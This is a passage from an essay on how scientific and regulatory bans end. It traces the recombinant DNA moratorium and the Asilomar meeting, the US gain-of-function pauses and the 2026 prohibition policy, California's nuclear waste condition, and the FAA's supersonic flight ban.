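The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, which met in April 1974 and published a letter in *Science* on 26 July. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give a strain of bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that it did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the period, adds that the committee did not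 ask anyone to defer experiments with ordinary animal DNA, but warned scientists not to undertake them lightly.

The halt was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Research could therefore resume if biologists found a way to keep the bacteria from surviving outside the laboratory, even if they did not yet know whether the bacteria caused cancer.

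The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory body that would oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early the next year. The halt therefore came with an approximate date for its first review and a proposal for who should produce the missing knowledge.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and says everyone observed it, despite protests from many scientists. Compliance was fairly easy because few laboratories could yet do the work, and those that could gave up only certain experiments, which they expected to resume within a year.

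### The Asilomar meeting

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and journalists present. Three working groups had prepared proposals on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The participants disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were, and nobody had measurements that could settle the question.

The scientists at the Asilomar meeting matched precautions to a rough estimate of the risk. Their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), concluded that most recombinant DNA work should go ahead if researchers made containment part of the design of each experiment. It sorted experiments into four classes, from minimal to high risk, with stricter containment for each higher class. A few experiments, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and of genes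 for toxins, stayed on hold because no existing containment seemed good enough.

*Trust in Science*, an article comparing the episode with the later debate over heritable genome editing, describes the 1974 ban as refined and partly lifted at Asilomar. The complete halt on the two types of experiment had lasted seven months.

Laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes with sealed cabinets and filtered air, but these fail when someone makes a mistake. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, and others proposed weakening the bacterium itself so that it would die if it escaped, which became the most original part of the scheme. Nobody had such a strain in February 1975, but the meeting still made some experiments conditional on one, much as Congress had required a clean car in 1970 without knowing how manufacturers would build it.

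### The 1976 guidelines and the bacterium that could not escape

The guidelines NIH issued in June 1976 defined four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, P2 added restricted access and precautions against airborne droplets, P3 required air pressure that kept air flowing inwards, and P4 was a sealed facility of the kind used for the deadliest viruses.

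The guidelines also defined three levels of biological containment for *E. coli*. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which had lived in culture for decades and colonised the human gut poorly. EK2 required laboratory tests showing that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions resembling those outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this.

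The two kinds of containment worked together. A flask with 100 millilitres of dense culture holds about 10¹¹ bacteria, so if someone poured it down the drain, a strain that only just met the EK2 limit could leave

10¹¹ × 10⁻⁸ = 1,000 cells

that still carried the foreign DNA. The physical precautions made such a spill less likely, and the weakened strain made it less serious.

The required combination depended mainly on where the DNA came from. The table gives the rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers cloned random pieces of an organism's DNA without knowing which genes they contained.

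| Source of the DNA | Laboratory | Bacterial strain |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 in P3, EK2 in P4 |

The ranking was based on the plausible but untested idea that DNA from our closer relatives was more likely to contain viruses that could infect us. The test for the bacteria was much firmer. Anyone could submit a strain, and an expert committee could check its survival against a numerical limit. NIH had written an acceptance test before the product existed, in the terms used for car exhaust and CFCs.

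Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, produced the first strain to pass. He disabled genes the bacterium needed to make part of its cell wall, so it burst unless the researcher fed it a chemical that is scarce in the human gut. An early version survived by coating itself in a slimy sugar, and his group had to remove that ability too. Bile also killed the final strain, and sunlight easily damaged it. Curtiss named it χ1776 for the American bicentennial, and NIH certified it in December 1976.

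By then the formal halt had been over for almost two years, but work that needed an EK2 strain had still had to wait. Scientists obtained an officially checked safer design about twenty-nine months after the Berg letter. They also took the certification seriously. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

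### Testing the hazard itself

Scientists also tried to find out how large the danger was, which the 1974 letter had offered as the other way to end the moratorium. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections reviewed what it takes for *E. coli* to cause an epidemic. They concluded that K-12 lacked so many of the necessary traits that adding foreign DNA would not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Curtiss, who had wanted a broader moratorium in 1974, wrote to the director of NIH in 1977 that the work on his own strains and others like them had persuaded him that K-12 posed almost no danger.

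NIH scientists tested one of the original fears, that bacteria carrying viral DNA could infect animals with the virus. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses, into the K-12 strain of E. coli. Inside a P4 laboratory, the highest containment level, they fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. Living bacteria that carried the viral DNA on a plasmid did not infect the mice. Some other forms of the DNA did cause infection when injected, and critics argued that NIH was drawing too much comfort from one virus. The result was still substantial evidence, because polyoma was a severe test and the bacteria could have infected the mice.

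NIH relaxed the guidelines starting in January 1979, and a year later it allowed most experiments with K-12 in P1 laboratories. In October 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria. European scientists had built parallel arrangements. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the European Molecular Biology Organization ran an advisory committee on recombinant DNA from 1975 to 1980.

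Some people thought the process had been too lax. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist who had done important early work on DNA, objected in 1976 to using a bacterium that lives inside people, because nobody could recall a new organism once it had spread. Opponents also complained that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had judged the dangers themselves. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for about six months while a panel of residents reviewed the guidelines. The panel let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

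Others thought the halt had been unnecessary. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, came to think the halt was a mistake, and later evidence about K-12 partly supports him. If the ordinary strain was nearly harmless, the weakened one added little safety to most experiments. But nobody could have known this in 1974, and some of the best evidence came from work the halt had prompted. The delay was also short compared with the decades the method has been in use.

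### The flu researchers' pause, 2012–13

The term "gain-of-function research" literally covers a lot of routine work that gives microbes new properties, but the dispute began with bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but hardly ever passed from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Fouchier introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air.

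The researchers wanted to learn whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity first recommended that journals leave out the details, in case someone used them to make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. By the time it ended, the board had changed its mind and both papers were in print.

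Recombinant DNA researchers said in 1974 that they would stop until someone had evaluated or contained the hazard. The flu researchers paused to give themselves time to explain the benefits of their work and governments time to review their rules, and the virus in Fouchier's freezer was as dangerous after the pause as before it. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that American officials released two new policy documents in February 2013, the month after the pause ended. Malakoff and Enserink (2013), in *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*, describe new funding requirements for work on H5N1 and 14 other agents, which pleased many people but left some advocates of tougher oversight unhappy.

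### The funding pause of October 2014

Several accidents in 2014 changed the argument. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they happened at institutions with some of the best safety procedures in the country. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, and suggested a modern version of Asilomar.

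On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease.) Officials asked researchers with existing federal funding or private money to pause such work voluntarily. The pause covered tests of naturally occurring viruses only if the tests were likely to strengthen them in these ways.

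The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then the NIH director. An agency head could exempt work that was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, and over the next three years NIH exempted 10 of the 21, five on flu and five on MERS. The MERS projects show the problem with the definition. The natural virus does not infect ordinary mice, so researchers who wanted to test drugs had to adapt the virus to mice, make the mice susceptible to it, or both. Because an adapted virus causes worse disease in a mammal, the pause covered it, even though it may well be no more dangerous to people.

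### What the risk–benefit study could not estimate

Before the pause, experts had published estimates that were impossible to reconcile. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that staff in American high-containment laboratories caught about two infections per thousand laboratory-years, and assumed a 5–60% chance that someone infected with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic:

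0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 per laboratory-year

0.002 × 0.60 ≈ 0.001 per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 20 million and 1.4 billion people, which works out to an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. Fouchier replied that the calculation ignored the precautions in his own laboratory, where staff were vaccinated and worked with sealed equipment. He estimated less than one event in 33 billion years. The estimates differed by a factor of more than a million, mostly because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories, while Fouchier multiplied together the protection he expected from each safeguard. His method works only if the safeguards fail independently, but accidents often happen because one mistake defeats several.

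NIH commissioned a study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which published a report of more than a thousand pages in 2016. The firm could identify which changes to a virus would make an outbreak much worse by comparing an accident involving the modified virus with the same accident involving the natural one. It could not estimate how often accidents would happen because, it concluded, too little was known about how often people in biological laboratories make mistakes and how often those mistakes lead to infection. It assessed the benefits mainly in qualitative terms, since nobody can reliably estimate how much a particular experiment will speed up a vaccine.

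A relative risk estimate helps in choosing between two experiments, but deciding whether to allow either one also requires the absolute risk and some idea of how much is too much. The government could have used the pause to measure error rates, for instance by observing staff working with harmless microbes, but it had commissioned only a review of existing evidence. The 1974 committee, by contrast, had asked for new experiments on the hazard.

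### A review procedure ends the pause

In May 2016, the advisory board said that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight. It recommended an additional review before anyone funded work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly virulent and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. It also said that some experiments should not go ahead at all if the benefits did not justify the risks, but it did not list any.

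On 19 December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and the health department introduced the review. Proposals to make viruses more dangerous now had to pass an extra step before the final funding decision, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A departmental committee would consider, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether a less risky method could answer the same question equally well. The last condition resembles the essential-use test for CFCs, although no outside panel compared the applicants.

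Nobody had found that the experiments were safe or invented a safer way to do them. The White House had said in 2014 that the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy, and it adopted one. Officials could meet that condition by completing the policy, whatever it concluded about the hazard. The alternative, though, was to wait for an estimate that Gryphon had just said the data would not support.

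The dispute continued under this procedure. The committee reviewed only three projects in its first five years, partly because it saw only the proposals that funding officials chose to send. It approved further work by Kawaoka and Fouchier without announcing the decision, and Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the public could not see the reasoning. Defenders of the research replied that flu evolves whether or not anyone studies it, and that health agencies need to know which wild strains to worry about. Critics doubted that the experiments had improved surveillance much, because the effect of a mutation often depends on the rest of the virus.

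### From closer review to a funding ban

The Covid-19 pandemic gave the question far more political weight. Some people believe the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, where the United States had funded work on bat coronaviruses, while others think the evidence suggests it came from animals. In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would subject more studies to special review. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the policy was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Supporters at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health argued that existing restrictions were not enough, and that the policy set concrete rules on whether and how such work could go ahead.

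The policy never took effect. Institutions had prepared for a start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries and suspending such research in the United States at least until the new policy was complete. NIH put these measures into practice in June with its *Implementation Update* (2025). The University of Maine told its researchers that, of the projects that met the definition, NIH would terminate the foreign ones and suspend the rest.

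The 120-day deadline passed on 2 September 2025. The White House approved the replacement on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, almost eleven months late. The delay had little effect on the White House, but it prolonged the suspension for researchers. About 40 projects were on hold, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). If the order had ended the suspension at the deadline, officials would have had a reason to hurry, but a bureaucratic delay would have allowed dangerous projects to resume.

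### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has a definition in two parts. Research is dangerous gain-of-function research if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the harm from a biological agent worse
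- disrupting immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making it resist useful drugs or other measures, or evade detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. It also covers mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life and might escape the defences of existing plants and animals. It does not ban purely computational work, such as using software to design new agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports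 that a group of agencies will monitor that field.

Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition. A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes with less certainty, and agencies can fund it after a review:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal might fall into either category, and confirms the decision in writing.
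2. If it might, the researcher and a panel of at least five experts at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal, they add a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk.
4. A single national review board makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
5. The agency decides, and the institution's panel checks the project at least once a year.

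A researcher whose work unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years. Each year, the board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared free of such risks.

The line between prohibited and permitted research is hard to find. The policy prohibits research that carries a "substantial risk" of an outcome, and research has the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but neither phrase is defined by a number. A researcher might grow tuberculosis bacteria in the presence of a drug to see how resistance arises. This researcher is aiming for one of the seven outcomes, so whether the experiment is prohibited depends on whether it could have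 significant consequences for society, such as a surge in hospital admissions. Critics of the suspended projects point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which suggests a low risk, but a strain resistant to several drugs is a serious matter.

The policy says that some research clearly should not be done under any circumstances, but a footnote to the definition says that people should weigh the possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. An agency that applied the footnote could keep quite a lot of useful work out of the prohibited category, while one that ignored it could prohibit work on the adapted MERS viruses that NIH exempted after 2014.

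The policy does not clearly allow dangerous gain-of-function research to go ahead under better containment. A researcher's plan must change the experiment so that it is no longer such research, and the policy states that this is not a plan for carrying out that research. Under the 1976 guidelines, by contrast, researchers could do a riskier experiment in a better laboratory or with a weaker strain. Under the newer policy, an agency head can ask for a faster review, normally within 30 days, if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, but only if the benefits exceed the risks. The policy does not say that a faster review lifts the prohibition.

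The policy also sets no condition for ending the ban. The White House science office must review it at least every four years and should consider new risks and problems with implementation. Evidence that an old risk is smaller than people feared could presumably count too, though the policy does not mention it.

The 2025 suspension, by contrast, does have an end. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it will lift once agencies have issued their guidance and the review board exists, so that paused projects can go through the new process. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to give institutions that guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still described the paused projects as waiting for NIH. As in 2017, a project can restart when the procedure is ready, but this time the procedure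 may classify it as prohibited.

### Defenders and critics of the ban

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, promised strong oversight at his confirmation hearing. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that can endanger American lives. He argues that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that everyone involved in the rest must answer for the risks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, describes the new rule as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

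Few experts outside the government seem to find the policy clear. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) excerpts a *Science* article in which Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, says the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". He had cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, when other scientists were already calling its wording vague. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

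ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, says the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training so scientists can do the research safely (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This is roughly what happened after Asilomar, but it is a weaker answer for a virus that could start a pandemic, because training makes an accident less likely without limiting the damage if one happens.

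Both sides also have to deal with research the government doesn't control. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some existing policies apply only to federally funded work. The 2026 policy calls for institutions with federal grants to report privately funded projects of this kind, but stopping them would require a new law. A funding ban may therefore move some experiments to private or foreign laboratories that American officials cannot inspect.

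### Why one halt ended and the other became a ban

Biologists who cloned genes in the 1970s used bacteria only to copy the genes, so they could switch to a crippled strain such as χ1776 and lose nothing except convenience. In the most disputed flu experiments, researchers want to study the dangerous property itself. They can attach a protein from the surface of a flu virus to a harmless virus that infects cells only once, and learn which mutations help it enter a cell or avoid antibodies. But this cannot show whether the complete virus would spread through the air between animals, and for some questions there may never be a safe substitute equivalent to χ1776.

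The hazards also differ in how much experiments can reveal about them. Scientists could break the feared harm from recombinant bacteria into steps, such as surviving in the gut and passing on a virus, and test each in mice or in a dish. With an enhanced flu virus, the main unknown is how often a careful laboratory will have a catastrophic accident, and it takes a long time to learn that from experience. If laboratories have done such work for a total of *n* years without causing a pandemic, the highest annual risk consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3 ÷ *n*. A hundred laboratory-years without a pandemic would rule out only risks above 3% a year, thirty times the upper figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby. Ruling out that figure would take about 3,000 laboratory-years, and ruling out their lower one about 30,000.

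Politics mattered too. The scientists who called the halt on recombinant DNA research wanted to get back to work, many others hoped to use the method, and companies soon saw a market for it. Few laboratories do the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments, and after Covid-19 many voters and legislators saw them as a threat. The government probably would not have moved from review to prohibition in 2026 without the pandemic and a change of administration, since no new measurement of accident rates prompted the decision. But the 2017 arrangement was also easy to overturn because it rested on a committee's judgment, and its defenders had no test result to cite.

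The Asilomar approach is still used for most other biological research. In August 2026, three weeks after the release of the ban, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the old recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy for all biohazards. The new policy would still require stricter review for riskier experiments and would remove red tape for low-risk ones.

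## Bans that wait for a future finding and bans with no stated end

The halts on recombinant DNA and on enhanced viruses eased once rules were written. California set a condition that was harder to meet in 1976, when it stopped approving new nuclear plants until there was a proven way to dispose of their waste. Fifty years later there still isn't one, and the state is considering lifting part of the ban anyway.

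### California's nuclear condition

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Utilities had hoped that reprocessing plants would recover its uranium and plutonium, but by the mid-1970s commercial reprocessing was failing, and the federal government had no permanent site for the waste. In June 1976, Californians were due to vote on Proposition 15, an initiative that could have forced existing nuclear power plants to close. State legislators passed milder laws shortly before the vote, and voters rejected the initiative by about two to one.

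*Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), a case for repeal by the Independent Institute, a think tank, traces the ban to an amendment of the 1974 act that created the California Energy Commission. The text, in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, exempts four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre. Before the state can approve any other reactor, the commission must find that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The disposal must be permanent, so storage at the plant doesn't count. The commission must then report its finding to the Legislature, which can reject it.

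A companion section sets a similar condition for plants whose used fuel rods would have to be reprocessed, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. The state Legislative Analyst's Office notes that the two conditions have in effect created a moratorium.

The decision therefore passes through a federal agency, a state commission and the Legislature, and a company that wants to build a reactor controls none of them. A utility can't open a national waste repository, whereas a carmaker could meet the 1970 emission limits by inventing a better catalyst.

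The commission found in 1978 that neither condition held, and reaffirmed this in 2005. Congress had promised in 1982 that the government would start taking spent fuel by 1998, and in 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application two years later, and Congress stopped paying for the review.

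The federal regulator's staff nevertheless finished their technical evaluation in 2015 and concluded that the design met most of the safety requirements, but that the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. On that evidence, the main obstacle was political, and more engineering would not have removed it. California's condition, which looks technical, depends on a federal decision that Nevada has fought for decades.

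### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

Southern California Edison and Pacific Gas and Electric, which owned Diablo Canyon, argued that federal law overrode the ban. The Atomic Energy Act leaves radiation safety to the federal government, and federal regulators were still licensing reactors, expecting that a disposal site would follow.

In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that a state could not stop construction of nuclear plants out of concern for radiation safety. But states had always decided whether a power plant was needed and worth the money, and the Court accepted California's explanation that it had imposed its moratorium for economic reasons. If storage pools filled up before a repository opened, reactors might have to shut down or utilities might face large unforeseen costs. The justices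 declined to investigate whether safety had motivated the legislators. *Preemption*, an article in the *Natural Resources Journal*, also describes the moratorium as a legitimate way to avoid economic uncertainty.

The economic reason has weakened since then. Utilities moved older fuel out of full pools into steel and concrete casks beside the plants, so reactors did not have to close for lack of space. The federal government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take the fuel, which moves much of the cost from electricity customers to taxpayers. Cask storage does not satisfy the 1976 law, which requires a different solution to the build-up of fuel. Casks will not last for hundreds of thousands of years, but that is mostly a safety argument, which the Court said a state could not rely on.

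### States that changed their laws without a repository

More than a dozen states restricted new nuclear plants, many of them with conditions like California's. Several have since repealed or loosened these laws.

| State and year of law | Main condition for a new plant | What the legislature did |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 1979 | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Exempted the site of the existing Millstone plant in 2022 |
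| Wisconsin, 1983 | A disposal facility with room for the state's waste, and a benefit to customers | Repealed the law in 2016 |
| Kentucky, 1984 | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Required only an approved storage plan from 2017 |
| Illinois, 1987 | A federally approved means of waste disposal | Allowed small reactors in a 2023 law and large ones in a 2026 law |
| West Virginia, 1996 | A working national disposal facility, and acceptable cost | Repealed the law in 2022 |

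No repository was available for the waste when these states changed their laws. Legislators wanted to replace coal plants, reduce emissions or meet growing demand for electricity, and they no longer thought waste should decide whether to allow nuclear plants. Kentucky rewrote its condition so that utilities could meet it with methods they already used.

A condition for lifting a ban, if set in an ordinary statute, binds the agency that applies it, but the next legislature can repeal it by majority vote. The condition mainly determines what happens if legislators do nothing. This still matters because a ban can last for decades without majority support if no one wants to devote time and political capital to repealing it.

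In August 2026, California's legislators passed a bill to commission a study on partly lifting the ban (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*). Penn found them much less worried about spent fuel than about meeting the state's goal of getting all its electricity from clean sources by 2045.

Opponents of repeal still take the original condition seriously. In April the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, welcomed the defeat of AB 2647, a bill it had opposed. Its director said in *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* (Sierra Daily News) that after fifty years "we remain no closer to a responsible solution" for the fuel. The law's condition is indeed no closer to being met, but the state is also considering whether to run Diablo Canyon for longer, which would produce more of the same waste. If California accepts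 that extra waste, it can't easily argue that waste alone rules out a new plant, although a new plant would commit the state to producing waste for many more decades.

Repeal might change little in the near term. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, told Insurance Journal that no utility or independent power producer in California had "the slightest interest" in building more nuclear plants, given the cost (*California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban*, 2026). None of the changes in other states has yet led to a working reactor. It is hard to say how much electricity California has lost because of the ban, since high construction costs might have stopped the same projects anyway.

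### A limit on speed instead of noise

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its length. They merge on the way down into two sudden pressure changes, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so one flight can disturb people along its whole route.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of sonic booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, with about eight booms a day for six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms, but the test did not establish whether a quarter was too many.

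The FAA announced its ban on civil flight above Mach 1, the local speed of sound, in the Federal Register in March 1973. Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, and Concorde was not yet in service. The agency admitted there was no emergency, but it wanted to warn companies early not to design aircraft on the assumption that regular sonic booms over land would become legal.

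Some commenters had asked for a limit on the boom itself. The FAA replied that there was "no basis for establishing an 'acceptable' overpressure limit" (overpressure is the rise above normal air pressure). It noted that the industry's comments contained no evidence for a particular limit, or even that overpressure was the right measure of annoyance. Pilots could not tell how loud their boom was on the ground, and the same flight could produce different booms in different weather. But pilots could read their speed from an instrument, so a speed limit was easy to obey and enforce.

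These were good reasons in 1973, but the rule meant that a manufacturer gained nothing by halving its aircraft's boom. One commenter warned that nobody would finance small supersonic aircraft under such a rule, because a company would have to pay for design and testing before it could learn whether the result would be legal. The FAA answered that the company, not the public, should bear this risk. The Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) likewise stressed that an aircraft's proponent had to show that the aircraft was environmentally acceptable.

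The rule had narrow exceptions that let the FAA authorise flights in test areas for research, and flights elsewhere if the applicant showed that no measurable boom would reach the ground under any foreseeable operating conditions. The agency chose "measurable" over "audible" because a boom too faint to hear in one test might be audible on another day. An aircraft with a quiet but measurable boom therefore could not qualify for flights outside the test areas.

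The agency also agreed that it should review the rule as knowledge improved, but it set no date and named no result that would lead to a change. By mid-2026 it had issued only four special authorisations, all for tests or development, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026).

### Quieter booms and booms that never arrive

Engineers have tried two approaches, the first of which is to shape the aircraft so that its shock waves stay separate and reach the ground as a softer sound. In 2003 a modified F-5 fighter showed that a change in shape could alter the boom all the way to the ground. The FAA's *Civil Supersonic Airplane Noise Type Certification Standards and Operating Rules*, a 2008 policy statement, called such research promising but left the ban in place. In 2021 the FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* made test permits easier to request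 without changing the general rule.

NASA's X-59 aircraft first flew in October 2025. AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) says it is designed to reduce the sonic boom to a "thump". NASA plans to study how communities respond to this sound, and the results could supply the evidence the FAA lacked in 1973 for setting a noise limit.

The other approach, called Mach cutoff, works with existing aircraft shapes. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air near the ground is usually warmer than air at cruising height. The lower part of a descending shock wave therefore runs ahead of the upper part, and the wave bends upwards. If the aircraft flies more slowly than the speed of sound near the ground, the wave turns back before it gets there. In still air at 15 °C on the ground and −56 °C at cruising height, the fastest suitable speed is about

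340 metres per second ÷ 295 metres per second ≈ Mach 1.15.

An ordinary airliner cruises at about Mach 0.85, so this would be about 35% faster. Over 4,000 kilometres, cruising time would fall from about 4.4 hours to 3.3. Concorde flew at Mach 2, a speed at which people on the ground would hear the sonic boom in any weather. NASA measured the Mach cutoff effect in an earlier flight programme, and Boom Supersonic demonstrated it with its XB-1 aircraft on 10 February 2025.

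Wind and temperature vary along a route, so the crew needs a good forecast and a computer model to know how fast they may fly. Neither was available to crews in 1973.

### The order of June 2025 and the proposed rule

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard. The order gave the agency 180 days, according to the regulation-summary website PolicyRisk, so the repeal was due in early December. The FAA announced only a proposal, on 30 June 2026, and took comments until 17 August, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that Congress was considering its own supersonic bill that month. The ban applies until a final rule or a new law replaces it.

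Under the proposal, an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if its boom stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly eighteen times as strong. The operator would have to show the FAA, by measurement or an approved model, that it could meet the limit, and explain how its ordinary flights would stay within that limit. The agency would then make a finding that covered all such flights, instead of approving each test area separately.

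The FAA based the 0.11 limit on what Mach cutoff can achieve, not on how much noise people should have to accept. It says it still lacks the data to set a tolerable level. It used NASA's cutoff flights and a 1980 study of Concorde's faint secondary booms in New England to find the level at which only a low rumble and unheard pressure changes remained. The FAA states explicitly in the proposal that an aircraft like the X-59 would still gain nothing from a soft thump that exceeded 0.11.

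The FAA has thus solved the prediction problem it described in 1973 but has avoided deciding how loud is too loud. This seems a reasonable interim choice, because it permits some flights without imposing an untested noise on anyone. However, the proposal leaves out the louder "focus booms" that aircraft can make when accelerating or turning sharply, on the grounds that they are brief and affect small areas.

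A limit for quiet booms may take much longer. The UN's aviation agency does not expect to complete its standard before 2031. In the United States, the FAA promised in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) to issue a second proposal later in 2026, and the order requires final noise standards by June 2027. These standards must also cover take-off and landing, so the FAA does not expect a manufacturer to seek approval for an airliner under the first rule alone.

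If the proposal becomes final, the ban will end because a president ordered the agency to rewrite it. Boom's flight four months before the order contributed by making repeal look practical. But NASA had measured the same effect more than a decade earlier, and the 1973 rule did not require anyone to respond to the finding.

### Safety and "broad societal consensus"

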